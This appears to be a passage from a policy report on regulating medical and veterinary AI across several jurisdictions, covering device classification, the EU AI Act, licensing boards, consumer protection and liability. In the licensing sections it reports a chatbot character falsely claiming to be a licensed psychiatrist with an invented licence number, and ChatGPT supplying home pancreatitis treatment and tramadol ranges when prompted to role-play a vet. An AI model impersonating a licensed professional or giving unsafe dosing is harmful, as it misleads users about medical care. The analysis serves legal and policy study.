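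The hospital X-ray reader is therefore at least class IIa and needs a notified body. The same is probably true of the cardiovascular risk calculator that the FDA now allows onto the market without review. Rule 11 makes no exception for software whose reasoning a doctor can check, so the EU is stricter than the United States on decision support. The difference is smaller for wearables. A watch sold for monitoring hypertension falls under Rule 11, but a company that sells the same watch for wellness can argue, as WHOOP did in the United States, that it isn't a device.

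Rule 11 may soon become less strict. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device regulations to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025), and Gleiss Lutz reports that the proposal would amend Rule 11. National governments began examining the text article by article in March 2026. They welcomed its aims, but according to a progress report from the Council of the EU (2026), it needed more work before they could agree a common position.

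### How the AI Act attaches to medical devices

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, whose providers must meet standards for training data, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among others. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The first is through existing product law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two conditions, both of which must hold:

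1. The AI is itself a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the act's Annex I, or is a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires a third party to assess the product.

The Medical Device Regulation is on the AI Act's list, so guidance from the MDCG (2025), a group of national device authorities, treats AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk, but not ordinary class I devices or those that a hospital makes for its own use. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), suggests that even class I software would be high-risk. The MDCG's reading is more convincing, because the second condition for high-risk status is that a device needs outside assessment, and ordinary class I devices don't. The disagreement affects few products today. It would matter more if the revision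 of Rule 11 moved a lot of software into class I, because on the MDCG's reading that software would no longer need assessment by a notified body or have to meet the high-risk requirements.

According to the draft guidelines, the AI Act "does not in itself extend the scope" of product law to new products. It therefore adds duties for the hospital X-ray reader, which already needed an assessment, but adds none by this route for the dog X-ray reader, which didn't need one. The Commission explains this design as a way to avoid burdening low-risk products. But the dog X-ray reader falls outside the high-risk category because no listed law covers it as a medical device, not because anyone has judged its risk to be low.

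Wellness wearables are harder to classify. The draft does not exclude consumer products, and a smartwatch with Bluetooth is radio equipment, which another listed law covers. That law generally lets manufacturers assess the safety of their own products without a notified body, so a wellness watch would probably fail the second condition. However, the Commission treats some forms of self-assessment as equivalent to outside review when the manufacturer has to follow official standards.

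An AI system can also be high-risk, regardless of device law, if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes the triage of emergency patients. Osborne Clarke reports that the draft guidelines include software that prioritises people in an emergency department, even if it makes no clinical assessment, and that a chatbot judging the urgency of a mental health crisis could also be covered. If such a tool is also a medical device, it must comply with both laws. The category concerns services for people, so an app that tells an owner whether to take a dog to the clinic is unlikely to qualify.

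Another listed use is sorting people into sensitive categories by their biometric data. One example in the draft guidelines is a system that records how patients walk and assigns them to early or advanced stages of a disease. According to Osborne Clarke, the draft also counts heartbeats and the heart's electrical signals as biometric data. A wellness watch that grouped its users by inferred health could therefore be high-risk without being a medical device. This would close part of the wellness gap, but the guidelines are not binding.

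### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready.

| AI Act duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for new systems | 2 August 2026 |
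| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before that date | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices and other products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Older products get a further concession. If a company lawfully sells one unit of an X-ray reader before 2 August 2028, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The Medical Device Regulation still applies. The concession rewards companies for launching early and could discourage improvements large enough to count as a significant change.

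The trade association MedTech Europe reports that Parliament wanted to move the AI rules for devices into device law, so that companies would have one set of requirements. National governments wanted to keep both sets, and they prevailed. As a compromise, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so companies can skip the matching AI Act duty.

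### What a chatbot still has to do in the EU

The provider of a chatbot that is neither a medical device nor high-risk still has some duties under the AI Act. It must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This is already obvious to somebody who opens ChatGPT, so the duty is more useful for a chat window on a veterinary clinic's website, where a pet owner might think a nurse is replying.

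The provider must also mark generated content so that computers can detect it. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) includes chatbot responses among the content that companies need to prepare for. Companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the 2026 amendments they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

These duties apply whether the question is about a child or a dog, so they are among the few EU rules on AI that protect pet owners. But none requires the advice to be right. A chatbot can tell the parent of a badly dehydrated child to wait until morning and still meet all of them, as long as the parent knows it is an AI and the text is marked as AI-generated.

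The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would include a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The AI Office can demand information, inspect companies and fine them, but it has no standard of medical accuracy to enforce for a chatbot outside the high-risk category.

A general chatbot could still become high-risk by being used for emergency triage. Osborne Clarke explains that, under the draft guidelines, a reasonably foreseeable use counts as part of a system's intended purpose unless the provider explicitly excludes it in its documentation, advertising and terms of service. People predictably ask chatbots whether to go to hospital, so a provider that stays silent is taking a legal risk. The easiest solution is to write a thorough exclusion, which does nothing to improve the answers. The FDA,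 by contrast, can disregard such statements. (Compensation after an injury is a separate matter, under the EU's Product Liability Directive.)

### The British regulator and general-purpose models

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The British definition of a medical device also covers only products for human beings, so it excludes the dog X-ray reader.

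More software can stay in class I in Britain than in the EU. A device moves to a higher class if it allows "direct diagnosis", which the MHRA interprets to include making a diagnosis independently, providing decisive information for one, or claiming to help a clinician with diagnostic tasks. The hospital X-ray reader meets this test, so it needs an outside assessment. Software used by laypeople may meet it by giving even a tentative diagnosis.

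As in the United States, whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends for it. The MHRA wrote in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that one developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is.

The agency tests difficult cases in the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work together on problems with real products. On 5 February 2026 it held a workshop on intended purpose, attended by regulators, clinicians, companies, academics and patient representatives. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises the participants' views and stresses that the views are not agency policy.

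One of the two products delegates discussed was Nu, a health coach built on a language model. Its maker, Numan, offers it as a wellness tool but plans to add personalised explanations of blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary once it interpreted a person's medical data, or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. By that reasoning, ChatGPT Health is also close to it.

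The second product, TORTUS, listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. The company has declared it a class I device, but it could move up a class if it began to suggest diagnoses. Delegates also worried that automation bias could weaken its main safeguard, the doctor's check of the notes.

Delegates found it hard to tell lifestyle advice from medical advice by wording alone. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity drugs. They were also unsure whether telling somebody they are anaemic, rather than low in iron, amounts to a diagnosis. They agreed that "You have this disease" sounds like medical advice and that "You may have this disease" does not, because it leaves the decision to the user.

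That last distinction is weak because a company could train its chatbot to say "may" in every answer without making the advice safer. Delegates partly recognised this, as they considered disclaimers insufficient and wanted a product's status to depend on its actual functions and risks.

The delegates also described how the current rules can put careful companies at a disadvantage. If the maker of a regulated health tool blocks questions that it has not tested the tool on, users may turn to a general chatbot that answers anything. The delegates therefore strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. This would remove the unfair competition, but the MHRA cannot use its device powers on products that are not devices. The change would also stop people from getting harmless answers, such as what a word in a hospital letter means.

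Delegates also suggested some more modest ideas. A company could publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why its product is not a device and how the company prevents it from becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce these statements, but they would give doctors and patients something to check. Another idea was a light scheme to make every product used in health care visible, including those that are not devices.

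### Reform of the Veterinary Surgeons Act

Britain regulates veterinary care mainly through the Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966, which licenses individual vets and does not cover software approval. Between January and March 2026, the government consulted on replacing the Act and received 6,219 responses. On 9 July, the environment department, Defra, published its plans in *Our vision for a thriving veterinary sector* (2026). In *CVO*, the United Kingdom's chief veterinary officer, Middlemiss (2026), called them "the most significant reform of veterinary regulation in a generation".

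The reforms cover veterinary professionals, veterinary businesses, support for consumers and the regulator itself, but not premarket review of products. The proposed regulation of businesses could still affect AI indirectly. The regulator would set standards for clinics, inspect them and penalise those that fall short, so it might require a clinic to check an AI tool that reads X-rays before relying on it. Clients would also get binding redress for complaints.

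The new law is less certain to cover a company that advises animal owners through an app. The plans apply to businesses "providing veterinary and animal healthcare services", and a developer could argue that it provides only information. Parliament could settle the question by defining which businesses the law covers.

The new act has no fixed date. Defra promised it "as Parliamentary time allows", and the Starmer government, which published the plans, has since left office. Until Parliament replaces it, the 1966 act remains in force, alongside professional bodies' guidance for vets.

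### Canada

Canada's Food and Drugs Act counts products for diagnosing disease in animals as devices, but the Medical Devices Regulations made under the act exclude devices intended for animals. A company therefore needs no licence from Health Canada, the federal health department, to sell the AI tool that reads dog X-rays.

The act still gives some protection after sale, because it prohibits selling a device that may injure the health of its purchaser or user in normal use, and making false or misleading claims about a device's performance or safety. The first rule applies more clearly to a machine that gives a vet an electric shock than to software that misses a dog's tumour, since the dog is neither purchaser nor user. The second would apply if the company invented an accuracy figure, but, as in the United States, nobody has to check that figure before the product goes on sale.

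Canada sorts medical devices for humans into four classes. Devices in classes II to IV, which would normally include the hospital X-ray reader, need a licence from Health Canada before sale. In 2025 the department published guidance on what companies should submit for devices that use machine learning, including plans for later changes.

Health Canada's 2019 guidance on software excludes wellness apps and some decision-support software. The decision-support exclusion resembles the American one and does not cover software that replaces a professional's judgement. Unlike the American one, it also covers software that supports patients and their caregivers.

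This could make it more lenient toward chatbots. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports medical care and does not replace it, which is close to the wording of the guidance. An app that compares a child's typed symptoms with published guidelines might also qualify if it only helps the parent decide, though a tired parent may simply do what the app suggests.

Canada has no law like the AI Act that adds duties for such products. A proposed general law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

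### A country that does review veterinary AI

South Korea has reviewed at least some veterinary AI before sale. Its Animal and Plant Quarantine Agency, part of the agriculture ministry, had rules for approving veterinary devices by 2015. On 14 September 2022 the agency approved X Caliber, which reads dogs' X-rays, as the country's first software of this kind, according to K-ERC's *SKT launches country's 1st AI diagnosis for dogs* (2022). The telecommunications company SK Telecom developed it with five university veterinary colleges.

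| Place | Does device law cover animals? | Must veterinary AI pass a review before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No |
| European Union | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | No |
| Canada | The act does, the licensing rules do not | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, at least for some image software |

K-ERC reports that, measured against the diagnoses of imaging specialists, X Caliber was 86% accurate at detecting bone, joint and muscle diseases, 84% at detecting abnormal patterns in the chest and 97% at measuring the heart. These figures do not separate missed diseases from false alarms, which matter differently to a vet deciding whether to send a dog home. Approval therefore does not guarantee that the software is right about a particular dog.

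The product remained affordable for ordinary clinics after approval. The Korea Times (2022) reported a subscription price of 300,000 won a month, then about $213. According to the news site Autodiary, SK Telecom later added a tool that measures the left atrium, one of the heart's chambers, and the agency approved that too. This weakens the argument that any premarket review would keep veterinary AI off the market, although a large telecommunications company can afford the process more easily than a start-up.

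Only vets can use X Caliber, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Collaborates with 5 National Veterinary Colleges*. So its approval is a precedent for reviewing tools used in clinics, but not general chatbots that owners consult at home.

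## What licensing boards and consumer-protection agencies can do

A licensing body can discipline a vet for using diagnostic AI badly, even where no regulator examines diagnostic AI for animals. When owners use an app without a vet, the main controls are laws against unlicensed practice and deceiving customers.

### What licensing bodies expect of vets

In each American state, a veterinary practice act defines what only a licensed vet may do. AAVSB compares AI to a scalpel: a practice act regulates how a vet uses the tool, not the tool itself. In its March 2025 position statement, AAVSB supports innovation but expects vets to understand the risks and limits of AI, protect clients' data and, "when appropriate", obtain informed consent. The accompanying white paper places responsibility for using AI properly entirely on the vet.

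AAVSB gives an invented example in a presentation. A vet relies solely on an AI tool to read a Labrador's chest X-rays, and the tool classifies them as normal. Weeks later the dog turns out to have advanced lung cancer, which the tool missed because its training images included only one case of cancer that had spread to the lungs. The vet let the software replace professional judgement, did not review its output and did not tell the client about it. The client might sue for malpractice, and a board could discipline the vet for all of this, but it could not discipline the company that trained the tool, because the company has no licence.

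The College of Veterinarians of Ontario, which licenses the province's vets, takes a similar approach. Its position statement, *Embracing Innovation and the Digital Age in Veterinary Medicine* (2024), makes vets responsible for judging which digital tools to trust. Its later guidance, *Use of Medical Devices Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2024), adds that vets who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It suggests questions to ask the vendor: who designed the tool, how they trained and tested it, and how well it performed. The guidance does not claim legal authority, but the College may use its publications to decide whether a vet met professional standards.

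AAVSB and the College differ on consent. AAVSB recommends written consent each time AI plays any part in a clinical decision or interacts directly with an animal. It also recommends that the vet explain the tool's training data and known limitations, and offer an alternative that involves only people. For software that transcribes a consultation, a sign in the exam room and a chance to opt out could be enough. In its Ontario guidance, the College asks vets to be transparent with clients but does not mention consent. AAVSB's standard is better for an owner facing a decision about surgery, but a clinic that runs every X-ray through software would need a form for each one, and clients might soon sign without reading.

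The British Veterinary Association (BVA) represents vets but does not license them, so it can only advise. In *BVA calls for open-minded approach to AI use* (2026), it says vets are responsible for final decisions. It ranks uses of AI from "minimal" to "unacceptable" risk, with marketing near the bottom and automated diagnosis near the top. In its survey, 21% of vets in clinical practice already used AI tools.

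On 26 October 2026 the British Veterinary Association (BVA) launched an AI toolkit for its members. According to *BVA Launches AI Toolkit to Tackle Client Self-Diagnosis* (2026), published by the recruitment company Zenopa, the toolkit contains a template for a clinic's AI policy, a waiting-room charter, and videos on what to do when a vet disagrees with an AI tool. Almost half of the vets surveyed had no AI policy at work, and about a third did not know whether they had one.

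The toolkit also covers AI that clients choose for themselves, which AAVSB and the College can do little about. Vets estimated that about one in seven clients used AI in caring for their animals, and about two-thirds of vets had clients who used it to try to diagnose a problem. A vet can correct a chatbot's mistake during an appointment, but some owners use AI to decide whether to book one, and a vet may never meet the owners it wrongly reassures.

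### Judging a tool without its performance data

AAVSB tells vets to avoid AI tools without performance data, but acknowledges that companies do not typically report such data for veterinary AI. Following this advice strictly would rule out most diagnostic tools on sale. Ideally, AAVSB says, vets would know a tool's accuracy for each species, breed and abnormality, but those figures do not exist. It therefore asks vets to judge whether each finding is plausible, given how the company trained the tool. For example, a vet should be suspicious if a tool finds several abnormalities in an English bulldog's skull but its training data included few flat-faced breeds.

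This works when the software reports something that the vet can look for on the image. It works less well when the software misses a tumour, because a normal result is plausible. AAVSB's presentation advises vets not to give AI a task that neither they nor another person can check. That rule is sensible, but the clinics that would gain most from an AI reader are those with nobody trained to check it.

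Vets who refuse to use AI might eventually face a professional risk too. AAVSB expects that consulting AI could become common practice, and that a vet who doesn't consult it might then fall below the standard of care.

One remedy is for companies to disclose more. In June 2026 the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance, a British group, published a draft *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice*, which lists 23 kinds of information that vendors should provide. The framework sets its highest expectations for tools that influence triage, diagnosis or treatment. Their makers would describe how the tools can fail, whether anyone outside the company has tested them, and whether an update has changed their accuracy.

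For diagnostic tools, the draft asks for sensitivity (the share of sick animals that the tool detects) and specificity (the share of healthy animals that it clears). It also asks how common the disease was among the animals tested, because this strongly affects how far a vet can trust a positive result. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a type of tumour:

| | Specialist hospital | Ordinary clinic |
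|---|---|---|
| Dogs tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dogs with the tumour | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 45 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 32% |

A company could truthfully advertise the 90% figure from the specialist hospital, even though two out of three alarms would be false in an ordinary veterinary clinic.

The draft is voluntary, and vendors would choose their own risk categories. Clinics would have to check those choices using information mostly from the vendors. A large chain of clinics could refuse to buy from companies that disclose too little, but a single clinic has less bargaining power. The BVA wants Britain's veterinary regulators to regulate AI tools actively and developers to publish their validation data.

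Licensing boards could also check how clinics use AI before something goes wrong. About half of the boards in North America regulate veterinary premises as well as people, and AAVSB suggests using inspections to educate clinics about AI. Otherwise, boards act mostly on complaints, so they may not hear about errors that owners don't notice, such as a missed tumour.

### Apps with no vet behind them

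In another of AAVSB's invented cases, an owner describes a pet's symptoms to a clinic's scheduling chatbot, which replies that the pet may have pancreatitis and recommends fluids and a 24-hour fast. AAVSB says that whether this counts as practising veterinary medicine may depend on how specific the advice is. A board could at least investigate the clinic's vets, since practice acts often forbid vets to help an unlicensed person practise, but it would have no vet to investigate if the owner got the same advice from ChatGPT at home.

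The wording of state law determines whether the company behind such an app is practising without a licence. Two organisations publish model acts that states can adapt, and the acts lead to different answers.

Under AAVSB's *Veterinary Medicine and Veterinary Technology Practice Act Model (PAM) with Commentary* (2025), "an individual" practises veterinary medicine by diagnosing or treating a "patient", which means an animal already receiving care from a vet or veterinary technician. A literal reading would exclude an app, because a company is not an individual and a dog whose owner has consulted only the app is not a patient. It would also exclude an unlicensed person who operated on a dog that had never seen a vet, which cannot be what AAVSB intended. The model includes a provision for liberal interpretation, so a court might read it more broadly.

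The AVMA's *Model Veterinary Practice Act* (2025) fits software better. It covers diagnosing or treating animal disease "by any method or mode", does not require the animal to be a vet's patient, and defines "person" to include companies. It does not require a veterinarian-client-patient relationship for general advice or for judgements about urgency that stop short of a diagnosis. An app that tells an owner to see a vet tonight might be giving only this kind of advice, though the model act does not say that an unlicensed company may give it. An app that names pancreatitis and recommends a fast goes beyond such advice.

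Under California's *Business and Professions Code Section 4826* (2025), a person practises veterinary medicine if they diagnose, prescribe treatment, or present themselves as doing such work. The state's veterinary board could argue that a company diagnoses through its app. The company could answer that it only supplies information and that the animal's owner decides what to do.

Free speech law could also limit the boards. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that Texas had violated a licensed vet's right to free speech by stopping him from advising owners online about animals he had not examined. An app company could similarly argue that its answers are speech, although the ruling does not mean that people without a license can diagnose pets.

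No veterinary board appears to have publicly taken action against an app or chatbot, though boards do pursue people. In April 2025 the California Veterinary Medical Board (2025) imposed a $5,000 penalty on a respondent who had violated the state's licensing law, and ordered the respondent to stop and to have the phone company disconnect any number in the unlawful advertising. Disconnecting a phone number would do little to stop an app whose owner is in another country.

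On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, which hosts chatbot characters, according to the National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). One character, Emilie, had told an investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, reports that Emilie also gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. In the complaint, quoted by Law360, the board argues that claiming a licence in this way is itself unauthorised practice. The board asked the court to stop the conduct but did not seek damages. The company responded that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers.

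A veterinary board could bring a similar case against a chatbot that claimed to be a vet. The argument would not work against a chatbot that gives risky advice without claiming a licence. When the AAVSB asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a vet and explain how to treat a dog's pancreatitis at home, ChatGPT answered that it was not a vet and then described the treatment. Asked about the painkiller tramadol, it declined to give an exact dose but gave a typical range by body weight.

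### State laws on AI clinicians and therapy

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bars AI developers and companies that deploy AI from using words in the AI's advertising or answers that imply that a licensed person is giving the advice. The law covers every profession licensed under the "healing arts" part of California's code, which includes vets. An app that introduced itself as "Dr Lopez, your vet" would break the law, and each use of the title would count as a separate violation. The veterinary board could seek a court order to stop it.

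The law may change little for doctors. Staff at the Medical Board of California (2025) believed that existing law already prohibited this conduct. The new law also does not stop an app from diagnosing a dog, as long as nothing suggests that a licensed person is doing so.

Illinois and Nevada restrict the service itself, but only for mental health. Illinois lets therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work, but bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients. Nevada prohibits companies from offering AI that is programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and restricts what companies can do with users' data.

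| State | Main rule | Maximum penalty per violation | Covers vets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (AB 489) | AI may not imply that a licensed person is giving advice | Depends on the profession's own law | Yes |
| Illinois | AI may not provide therapy | $10,000 | No |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI as mental health care | $15,000 | No |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI | $2,500 | No |

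A veterinary version of the Illinois law would protect owners from bad diagnoses, but it would also remove a source of help for those who cannot reach or afford a vet. California's approach would keep that help available but would not regulate the quality of the advice.

Federal law could override some of these rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a national framework to replace many of them. The order did not cancel any state law, because doing so would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Even without AB 489, California's boards could try to use their older licensing laws, which apply to both people and software.

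### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not a product is a medical device. A company needs reliable scientific evidence for a health claim before advertising it.

The FTC's case against Aura Labs shows how this works. From 2014 to 2015, the company sold a phone app called Instant Blood Pressure for about $4 or $5. Users placed a finger over the phone's camera and held the phone against their chest, and the app displayed a blood pressure reading. Aura advertised that the app was as accurate as an ordinary cuff.

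In its 2016 complaint, the FTC alleged that the readings were much less accurate than a cuff's and that the advertising was therefore deceptive. It also accused one of the company's founders of posting a five-star review without disclosing his connection to the app. An independent study published that year in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that the app missed nearly four-fifths of people with high blood pressure.

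Aura settled in December 2016. The court order barred it from making similar claims without sound evidence and included a judgment of about $596,000, roughly what the app had earned. The FTC suspended the payment because the company could not afford it. The app had been off the market for more than a year by then, so the order mainly prevented Aura from making such claims again.

The case depended on Aura's claim that its app measured blood pressure as accurately as a cuff. The FDA's wellness policy rules out such claims for blood pressure watches, so the FTC has less to challenge. The FTC could still argue that selling a dangerously inaccurate product is unfair, but it would have to show substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits did not outweigh.

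The same powers cover products for animals. In 2016 Mars Petcare settled FTC charges over advertisements claiming that its Eukanuba food could extend dogs' lives by 30% or more. A company that invented an accuracy figure for its dog X-ray reader could face a similar case. The FTC has also challenged AI sold as a substitute for a professional. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer.

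State attorneys general have similar powers. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

### Health data and animal records

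The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally does not cover a wellness app or chatbot that people use on their own. If someone downloads their hospital records and uploads them to such a product, HIPAA usually stops protecting that copy.

The FTC covers part of this gap. Under its Health Breach Notification Rule, many health apps outside HIPAA must notify users if somebody obtains their health data without permission. The FTC also counts a company's own unauthorised sharing as a breach. In 2023 GoodRx, a drug discount service, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the agency alleged that it had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and others. Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further by requiring companies to get consent before collecting health data beyond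 what they need to provide a service, and by letting consumers sue.

These laws protect information about people's health, so a dog's diagnosis falls outside them. General privacy laws may still cover the owner's name, address and payment details. Licensing law offers more protection when a vet is involved. AAVSB's model act forbids vets from disclosing information they learn from clients in their professional work, and extends the ban to anyone with access to an animal's medical records. In states that adopt that wording, this duty could arguably cover an AI company that processes a clinic's records.

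AAVSB warns that some AI companies' contracts let them use or sell a clinic's data without notifying its owner, and advises vets to refuse such terms. An animal owner who types the same medical history into a chatbot has no vet to read the contract, and is protected mainly by general privacy law and the company's own promises, which the FTC can enforce.

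## Liability when advice harms a person

A lawsuit can win compensation for the injured person, which licensing boards and the FTC rarely provide. Take the 58-year-old man whose chatbot suggested an antacid for chest pain that had spread to his arm. Suppose he was having a heart attack, stayed home overnight because of that answer, and now has a permanently weakened heart. In the United States, he would sue under state law and face several legal obstacles before a jury could award him anything.

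### Whom to sue

The obvious defendant is the company that runs the chatbot. If it built the chatbot on another company's model, the man could try to sue the model's developer too. A federal judge in Florida allowed a claim of this kind in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early and influential chatbot case. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that the underlying model came from Google, which had helped build it into the app. In May 2025 the judge ruled that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component.

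In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any model developer liable for whatever other companies build with its model, and that developers would then stop licensing their models. The risk is real, but Garcia alleged unusually close ties between the two companies. A developer that sells the same access to every customer could argue that it did much less than Garcia alleged.

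Plaintiffs can sue individuals as well as companies. The *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed by the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025, lists as defendants several OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if the seller was careful. The rule generally does not apply to services or ideas. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe the prevailing theory that software is not a product.

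Strict product liability is especially difficult to apply to advice, as a case about a mushroom guide shows. Two people needed liver transplants after they relied on the guide and picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* that the information in the guide was not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. However, the court accepted that an aeronautical chart could be a product, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one too.

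The judge in *Garcia* treated Character.AI as a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His criticism is strongest for health advice. Garcia could point to missing age checks, but the man with chest pain relied on the chatbot's words. His lawyers would have to present the bad answer as a design fault, for example by arguing that the company should have built in a check for emergency symptoms.

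OpenAI describes ChatGPT in court filings as a "software-based service". According to the National Law Review, this description would decide the cases if a court accepted it. It would probably defeat the strict liability claims, but service providers can still be liable for negligence. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products but let the users' negligence claim continue.

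### What counts as a defect or negligence

One test for a defect is whether a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Raine's parents rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test is hard to apply to a chatbot whose maker invites health questions but also warns that the answers may be wrong.

Another test is whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, which often depends on whether a safer design was feasible. One wrong answer proves little under this test, because any chatbot will sometimes be wrong, so the man's lawyers would need error rates. Suppose 100,000 people ask the chatbot about chest pain, 5,000 of them are having heart attacks, and the chatbot wrongly reassures 200 of those 5,000. An extra safety check would reduce that number to 50, but would send another 4,750 people to emergency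 departments unnecessarily. A jury could reasonably decide that the company should have added the check.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that generative AI may not fit the usual analysis of design defects, because no programmer wrote the harmful answer and even developers cannot explain exactly why a model produced a particular answer. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because an expert can run the model with and without a safeguard and count the dangerous answers without knowing how it works internally. The man's lawyers would first need access to the model and the company's test results, which they could seek through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence.

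A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care. In *Garcia*, the judge found that the companies owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A health chatbot's maker could face the same argument. The man might also cite the tests for false reassurance that the FDA proposed in a discussion paper as evidence of what a careful company would check, although a court might give such a paper little weight.

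### Causation and the user's choice

The man would have to show that he would probably have avoided the injury if the chatbot had answered properly. His chat history would help him by recording what he asked and what the chatbot replied, but it could also help the company. OpenAI argued in *Raine* that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused Adam Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

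The medical evidence could be a bigger problem. Suppose that out of 100 men with the same symptoms, 20 have lasting heart damage even with prompt treatment, and 32 have it if they wait overnight. The delay then accounts for only 12 of the 32 injuries, or 37.5%. Under the traditional rule the man would lose, because he would probably have had the damage anyway. Some states let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery in malpractice cases, but it is unclear whether their courts would extend this to chatbots.

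The company would also argue that the man chose to stay at home. That choice does not necessarily defeat his claim if the company could foresee it. A company that invites people to ask what their symptoms mean should expect some of them to act on the answer. However, most states would reduce his compensation by his share of the blame, so if a jury valued his losses at $1 million and found him 30% responsible, he would receive $700,000. In many states, he would receive nothing if he was mostly to blame.

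OpenAI has a stronger argument when a user hurts someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. In the chest pain case, the victim was the user, and he had described his symptoms to the chatbot.

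### The company's defences

A disclaimer can serve as a warning, but a man who reads a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes does not learn from it that the pain in his arm may signal a heart attack. A disclaimer can also be part of a contract, but American courts generally do not let sellers of consumer products use contracts to escape strict liability for physical injuries. The rules on waiving negligence claims vary by state. An arbitration clause may help the company more, because it can move the dispute from a public court to a private arbitrator.

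The free speech defence is unsettled. In *Garcia*, the companies argued that the First Amendment protected users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge let them raise this right, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. Goldman considers this plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech and the real question is who the speaker is. The free speech organisation FIRE also criticises the judge's analysis as cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman's point about words is persuasive, but a court could accept it and still not protect a company that gives bad medical advice, because doctors also advise patients in words and patients can sue them for malpractice.

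The mushroom case gives companies a better argument, because the court also found that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. But a chatbot company is more like the author than the publisher, since its own software writes the answer.

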